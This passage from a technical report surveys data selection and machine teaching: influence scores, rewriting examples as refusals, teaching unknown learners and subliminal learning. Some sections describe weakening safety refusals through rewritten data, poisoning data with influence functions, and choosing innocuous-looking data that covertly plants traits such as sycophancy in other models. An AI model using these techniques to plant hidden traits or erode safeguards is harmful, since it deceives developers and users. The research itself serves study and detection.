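ZOIF beat random selection by 2.3 points on average, but nearly all of the advantage came from SQuAD. Every kind of fine-tuning in the table lowered the model's MMLU score, and random selection lowered it the least.

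ZOIF's result may not come from accurate influence estimates. When He and colleagues replaced the estimated gradients with exact ones in the same version of the method, the average fell from 52.0 to 50.2. Their estimates used 30 random directions, which for a model with a million trainable parameters would give a single estimate a cosine similarity of only about 0.005 with the true gradient. Averaging over several target examples improves this.

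A teacher that selects data repeatedly during training can also save computation by reusing old gradients. Su and colleagues found that scores from gradients 40 steps out of date ranked the pool almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Selecting by these scores still missed 10% to 22% of the examples that belonged in the top tenth. Only candidates near the cut-off can move in or out of the selection, so they recomputed the gradients of the best-scoring 30%. This recovered the correct top tenth in all seven of their tests and cut the gradient computation from 66 minutes to 18. The method saves time only from the second selection onward, because the first needs a gradient for every candidate.

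### Reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Finding a good training set for a task is easier than finding examples that move one behaviour up or down on demand. Luo and colleagues cite two studies in which reweighting influential examples often had little advantage over reweighting random ones: *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Lee and colleagues, 2026).

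Such a failure could mean either that the scores pick the wrong examples or that changing the weights is a poor way to use the right ones. The experiment on unanswerable questions, described at the start of this report, distinguishes these explanations by using the same examples in different ways.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B on 64,000 instructions and responses, which they ranked with EK-FAC. They then took 1,600 examples from the end of the ranking that should make refusals more likely and 1,600 from the end that should make them less likely.

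One example near the top was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original response was a refusal. An example near the bottom was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original response was a confident comparison.

Doubling the weight of the chosen examples or deleting them had no reliable effect. Other weights did no better, and neither did changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600. In several cases, a larger change moved the rate further in the wrong direction.

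For the rewrites, Luo and colleagues replaced each response with one of 80 general refusals, such as a statement that the model couldn't verify the premises of the question. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model then declined:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top of the ranking rewritten | Bottom of the ranking rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
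| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Replacing the responses with statements of willingness to help had the opposite effect, and the chosen examples again changed the models more than random ones. Rewriting more examples generally produced a larger change.

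In the one-parameter learner, changing an example's label can move θ to values that reweighting the example can't reach. Deleting (2,1) raises θ from 1 to 1.33, and doubling its weight lowers θ to 0.86, but no weight can bring θ below 0.5 or above 1.33. Changing the label to 6 brings θ to 2, and changing it to −4 brings θ to 0. Similarly, deleting the response about music only removes a bad example, while rewriting it as a refusal replaces it with a useful one.

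### What the ranking finds

Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking worked well. On OLMo2-1B, ranking examples by the absolute value of their scores also worked well. The scores therefore seem more useful for finding examples that affect the behaviour than for determining whether each one currently helps or harms it.

Simpler ways of finding relevant examples did not work as well. Luo and colleagues trained a probe to detect from a model's internal state whether a question was unanswerable, then rewrote the examples with the strongest signal. Rewriting these examples to weaken refusals worked about as well as rewriting those chosen by the influence ranking. Rewriting them to strengthen refusals had little effect, probably because many already contained refusals. Selecting examples by TRAK, gradient similarity, gradient length or loss also had smaller lasting effects.

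Most of the extra refusals were on questions with unknown answers or false premises, as Luo and colleagues intended. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting random examples often had at least as much effect. The changes were still far from precise. For OLMo2-7B, the figures imply that for every 100 unanswerable questions in the test, correct refusals rose from 47 to 63, while refusals of answerable questions rose from roughly 14 to 30. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%.

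A second experiment on OLMo2-7B aimed to make the model refuse more harmful requests. Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals raised its score on the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a safety test, from 79.2% to 88.0%, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 79.5%. With the top-ranked examples, however, the model's score on XSTest, which checks that a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous, fell from 51.6% to 25.2%.

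Selection mattered less when the aim was to lower the safety score. Rewriting top-ranked responses as agreement lowered the WildJailbreak score to 33.4%, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 34.6%. The gap was larger on HarmBench, another safety test, where the score was 41.6% with top-ranked responses and 63.1% with random ones.

Reweighting may have failed because changing the weights of 2.5% of the data has too small an effect to stand out from other changes in training. Or the scores may have been inaccurate, as EK-FAC's were for Gemma-2B in the tests of MAGIC, where exact metagradients did well. Luo and colleagues didn't test metagradients, so their results are stronger evidence against reweighting guided by EK-FAC than against reweighting in general.

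A teacher could also choose which examples to rewrite more directly, by using influence functions to estimate the effect of each rewrite. Luo and colleagues calculated this to explain their results rather than to choose examples. They found that rewriting moved the estimated influence in the intended direction and changed its sign for examples from the bottom of the ranking.

In *Infusion*, Rosser and colleagues (2026) had already used influence functions to edit training examples for data poisoning. However, Luo and colleagues report that the effects were reliable only for image models and that in language models they faded with longer training.

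Rewriting also requires the teacher to know what the new response should be. This is easy for refusals, because one of 80 stock sentences will fit almost any question. But to teach a model to solve harder mathematics problems, the teacher would have to write a correct solution to each one.

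## When the learner is not the one the examples were chosen for

A teacher who believes the learner has λ = 1 adds (2,9) to bring it to θ = 2. If λ is really 3, training on the four examples gives θ = 28/16 = 1.75, and adding (2,11) instead would have given θ = 2. The example (10,21) also brings the λ = 1 learner to exactly θ = 2, and it would have brought the λ = 3 learner to 1.96, because the penalty matters less when the input is large.

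This mistake matters less if the teacher uses influence scores only for ranking. The predicted increase in θ from adding (2,9) is 1.4 when computed with λ = 1 and 1.22 with λ = 3, while the true increase for the λ = 3 learner is 0.92. But the four candidates in the earlier pool rank in the same order for both learners.

The coreset of (2,1) and (2,3) still matches the full data when λ changes from 1 to 3. Its weighted totals equal those of the full data, so both give θ = 10/12 when λ = 3. The single example (1,2), which matched the full data at λ = 1, gives only 0.5. The coreset's guarantee covers every solution of the form y = θx but no others, and the coreset fails for a learner that also fits an intercept. Without a penalty, the three original examples give this learner a flat line at y = 2, but both coreset examples have the input 2, so they don't determine a slope.

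### Correcting for a partly known learner

Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that corrects for the teacher's wrong assumption about λ. The target is 1, and a teacher who assumes λ = 1 gives the example (1,2). The learner has λ = 2, so it would end at 2/3. If it knows what the teacher assumed, it can calculate that the assumed learner would have reached 2/(1 + 1) = 1. It then replaces the example with (1,3), which gives 3/(1 + 2) = 1. The learner has already calculated the target by then and could adopt it directly, so replacing the example is more an illustration than a practical method.

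More often the teacher has to find out about the learner. If the teacher knows that the learner uses ridge regression but doesn't know λ, no fixed set of examples is guaranteed to reach a target other than zero. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking the learner for predictions. In the running example, the teacher could ask for a prediction at x = 3 before adding any examples. An answer of 3 means λ = 1, and an answer of 2.5 means λ = 3.

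If the answers are noisy, the teacher can keep a probability for each possible λ and update it after every answer. A question at x = 30 would be more informative, because the two answers would be 30 and 25 and the same amount of noise would obscure the difference much less.

Probing doesn't help when one teaching set has to serve several learners. Suppose a teacher must give the same example, with an input of 2, to one learner with λ = 1 and another with λ = 3. No label teaches both. Zhu and colleagues give two ways to compromise:

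- Worst-case teaching minimises the largest risk among the learners. Here the best label is about 9.93, which brings the learners to 2.13 and 1.87, equally far from the target.
- Average-case teaching minimises the expected risk, so it needs a probability for each kind of learner. If 90% of learners have λ = 1, the best label under squared error is about 9.16. The common learner reaches 2.02 and the rare one 1.77.

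Choosing a better input helps more than refining the compromise between the two learners. With an input of 10, worst-case teaching brings both to within 0.02 of the target.

### Teaching a black box

These remedies require a list of possible learners. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) study a teacher who doesn't know which concepts the learner is considering. They assume only that these concepts include the target and that the learner always fits every example it has seen.

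A teacher who can't interact with such a learner may have to show it everything. Suppose none of the 100 boxes from earlier holds a prize, and the learner already believes that only ten of them could. Opening those ten would be enough, but the teacher has to open all 100 because it doesn't know which ten they are.

Which examples are close to the boundary between the two labels depends on the features the learner uses, so choosing close examples may not help a teacher who doesn't know those features. Suppose the inputs (1,2,3), (2,1,3) and (2,3,1) have the label 1, and their negatives have the label 0. The learner looks at only one of the three positions and sets a threshold there. If it uses the first position, (1,2,3) and its negative are enough to teach it. Without (1,2,3), the learner could set the threshold at 1.5 and get that input wrong. The other two positions each need a different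 pair, so a teacher who doesn't know the position has to show all six inputs. With 1,000 positions, the same construction needs 2,000 examples, although two would be enough if the teacher knew the position.

Interaction removes most of this disadvantage. In each round the learner hands over its current classifier, and the teacher, who can't look inside it, tests it on every input in the pool to see which ones it gets wrong. Every input starts with a small weight and a random threshold. The teacher repeatedly doubles the weights of the misclassified inputs until those weights add up to at least 1, and shows the learner any input whose weight passes its threshold. Inputs that the learner keeps getting wrong are therefore the most likely to become teaching examples.

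Let t be the size of the smallest teaching set for a known learner, m the number of inputs and N the number of concepts the learner considers. The expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t log₂ 2m) × (ln N + ln 1/δ)

where δ is the accepted chance that teaching takes more than t log₂ 2m rounds. The teacher needs an upper bound on N but no other information about the concepts. In the case with 2,000 inputs, t is 2 and N is at most 7. With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 106 examples.

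The teacher can show fewer examples by asking the learner many questions. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the teacher must either test or show every input, because the learner might be wrong about any of them. Asking that many questions is practical when the learner is a program, but not when it is a human student.

The method also shrank training sets. On 4,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents, an SVM with curved boundaries needed 19 examples, which the teacher supplied in five batches. On 60,000 handwritten digits, another SVM needed 4,445. The procedure stopped when accuracy was within one percentage point of that from training on all the data, so the classifiers were close to the full-data ones but not necessarily identical. The guarantee also doesn't cover the ridge regression learner, which doesn't fit its examples exactly.

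### When teacher and learner use different features

*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) extends step-by-step teaching to a learner whose features and parameters the teacher can't see. The teacher still knows the learner's loss function. It asks the learner for predictions and works out which parameters, in its own features, would produce the same answers. It then chooses examples for a "virtual learner" with those parameters.

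If the learner reports exact numerical predictions, a teacher with d features can find the virtual learner's parameters by asking d suitably different questions. If the learner reports only a label, the teacher can only estimate those parameters, and it also needs to know the overall size of the learner's parameters.

Two learners that make the same predictions can respond differently to the same example. Suppose the real learner represents each input as twice the number the teacher uses. Its parameter is 0.5, so its predictions match those of a virtual learner at θ = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the teacher calculates that one step on (2,7) will bring θ to 2. The real learner's step is four times as large in the teacher's units, so it ends up at the equivalent of θ = 5.

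Liu and colleagues therefore prove fast convergence only when the steps are small enough given the mismatch between the teacher's features and the learner's. The teacher usually also has to question the learner again before each step. If the conversion between the two sets of features preserves lengths and angles, one set of questions at the start is enough, because the teacher can then calculate every later change in the learner.

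### Reusing a subset on another network

People often select data with one network and train another on it without any probing. Liu and Han tested this by training a ResNet-50 on subsets chosen with a ResNet-18, a shallower network of the same family. The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy minus that of a ResNet-50 trained on a random subset of the same size, in percentage points.

| Subset | Random, balanced by class | Herding | Forgetting | EL2N |
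|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | +2.2 | +2.0 | −26.1 | −46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10% | +1.8 | +5.1 | +1.1 | −19.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 30% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +3.1 | −10.8 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the effects of good and bad choices both carried over from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. With 10% of the data, herding gained 3.9 points for ResNet-18 and 5.1 for ResNet-50, while EL2N lost about 19 points on both. On CIFAR-10, herding did no better than a random subset with equal numbers from each class, so its advantage there may come entirely from the class balance. These figures average only two or three runs each and don't include selection time.

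The ranking of selection methods also stayed partly the same when the learner was ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Transformers compare patches of an image with each other, whereas a ResNet slides small filters across it. The rank correlation with the ResNet-18 results on Tiny ImageNet was 0.78. Forgetting and herding stayed at the top and EL2N near the bottom, but k-center fell from the middle to second-last.

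### The best kind of example depends on the learner

Even when a ranking is stable, the best examples at a particular subset size can change. In *Useful to Whom?*, Liu, Yin and Han (2026) looked for such a change by comparing subsets of easy images, which a network learns early in training, with subsets chosen by herding, which covered each class more broadly. Easy images usually work better in very small subsets and broad coverage in larger ones, so the better choice changes at a crossover size.

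They selected both kinds of subset with a ResNet-18 and kept the lists fixed while changing the network that trained on them. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels of detail, the crossover for ResNet-18 was 57 images per class. For a version with twice as many channels in each layer, it was 85. The accuracies were:

| Learner | Subset | 40 per class | 65 per class | 100 per class |
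|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Easy | 27.1% | 33.7% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Herding | 23.3% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Random | 19.2% | 30.4% | 38.3% |
| Double width | Easy | 26.0% | 31.4% | 37.2% |
| Double width | Herding | 19.9% | 28.2% | 39.3% |
| Double width | Random | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.6% |

At 65 images per class, a teacher who tested both subsets on ResNet-18 would choose herding. On the wider network, herding is 3.2 points less accurate than the easy subset, although it still beats random selection. The lists transferred well to the wider network. When that network chose its own easy images, the crossover was still at 85 images per class.

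The number of parameters doesn't explain the shift. Changing one setting in the last group of layers so that the network averaged over 64 image positions instead of 16 moved the crossover from 85 to 64 with the same subsets. On the full ImageNet dataset at normal resolution, varying the width fourfold moved the crossover by less than one image per class for one measure of easiness and by about seven for another. The large effect of width may therefore be specific to images with little detail.

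Switching to a vision transformer made a bigger difference. On the transformer, herding beat easy images at every size tested, from 25 images per class upwards. The easy images chosen by ResNet-18 beat random images by less than one point, while the herding subset, also chosen with ResNet-18 features, beat random images by one to three points. This transformer was far from its best accuracy and used a different optimiser, so the result may not hold for transformers in general. Liu and colleagues also tested only one method of covering a class.

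### Traits carried by unrelated text

Examples that seem unrelated to a trait can still teach it to some language models. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the setup described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a source model is told to love a certain animal and then writes sequences of numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers. A learner fine-tuned on the sequences sometimes names that animal as its favourite, although the animal never appears in the data.

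Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the effect is most consistent when the source and the learner start from the same model. A shared starting model isn't sufficient, though, because some models showed almost no effect even when they trained on their own output.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the details of fine-tuning. It was strongest when LoRA trained an intermediate number of added parameters, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, mattered too. In one test, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50% when they used the same system prompt in training and testing, but only to 13% when they removed the prompt for testing.

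Their conclusion that the effect is an artefact of LoRA is disputed. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that more varied data helps and that in a different setting the effect grows as LoRA trains more parameters.

Hu and colleagues offer another explanation for the failures, that the data contain the trait but the learner's training doesn't pick it up. If a model writes many responses under one system prompt, it gives those responses no higher average log-probability under any other prompt. One can therefore look for the hidden instruction by searching for the prompt that best fits the data. In tests with four animals, 18 of 20 searches found a prompt that named the right animal.

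The search also worked on data from models that had hardly changed after fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues altered the fine-tuning to make it more like learning a new system prompt, some of those models did acquire the preference. So the same examples may or may not give the same starting model the preference, depending on how it is fine-tuned.

### Small effects that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a mechanism that doesn't require a shared starting model. They assume that the log-probability of a response r to a question p under a system prompt s is approximately the dot product of two lists of numbers:

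log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

The lists φ(s) and ψ(p, r) each have about 10,000 entries. The first represents the prompt and the second represents the question and response, which is why the account is called log-linear.

Let φ(∅) be the list for an empty prompt. The difference v = φ(s) − φ(∅) is the direction in which the prompt s moves the model. An example (p, r) supports the behaviour if v · ψ(p, r) is positive, meaning that s makes the response r more likely. Most examples have a small positive or negative value, even when their content is unrelated to the behaviour.

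Fine-tuning on many examples with small positive values can change a model a lot. Suppose each of 10,000 examples moves a model by 0.05 towards some behaviour, and by 1 along the same unrelated direction, forwards or backwards at random. The movements towards the behaviour add up to 500, while the others mostly cancel, typically leaving a net movement of about 100.

Numbers written by a model prompted to love owls tend to have positive values for owls, because the model generated them under that prompt. The account also predicts that one can select existing examples with this property. Aden-Ali and colleagues did this with preference data, where each question has a better and a worse response. They chose the pairs in which the system prompt most increased the model's preference for the better response. A learner trained on pairs selected for Spanish answered in Spanish, although the data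 contained none.

This works across models only if different models have similar lists ψ for the same text. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, state this as a working assumption and also assume that fine-tuning changes φ(∅) much more than ψ. Like ranking by influence scores, adding up the examples' separate effects ignores their interactions.

There is good evidence that this kind of selection transfers between models. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that the effects carry over to other model families. Hu and colleagues used a model with one billion parameters to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs for each of two unwanted traits, one of them excessive agreement with the user. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the trait in that model and in four unrelated ones, most of them much larger. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that ordinary-looking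 text written by one model also carried favourable attitudes towards places and public figures to other model families.

The need for a shared starting model seems to depend on the examples. Number sequences rarely work without one, while varied, ordinary text can. This may be because models represent ordinary text in similar ways but differ more in how they represent strings of numbers, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

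Hu and colleagues' search can often reveal such a trait, though someone reading the examples one by one may miss it. They ran the search on the selected preference pairs using each of the five models. In almost all cases, at least one of three searches found a prompt from which another language model could usually guess the trait. Searches on randomly chosen pairs almost never found one. All of these datasets were built to carry a trait, so it is less clear how well the search would work on data where the effect arose by accident.
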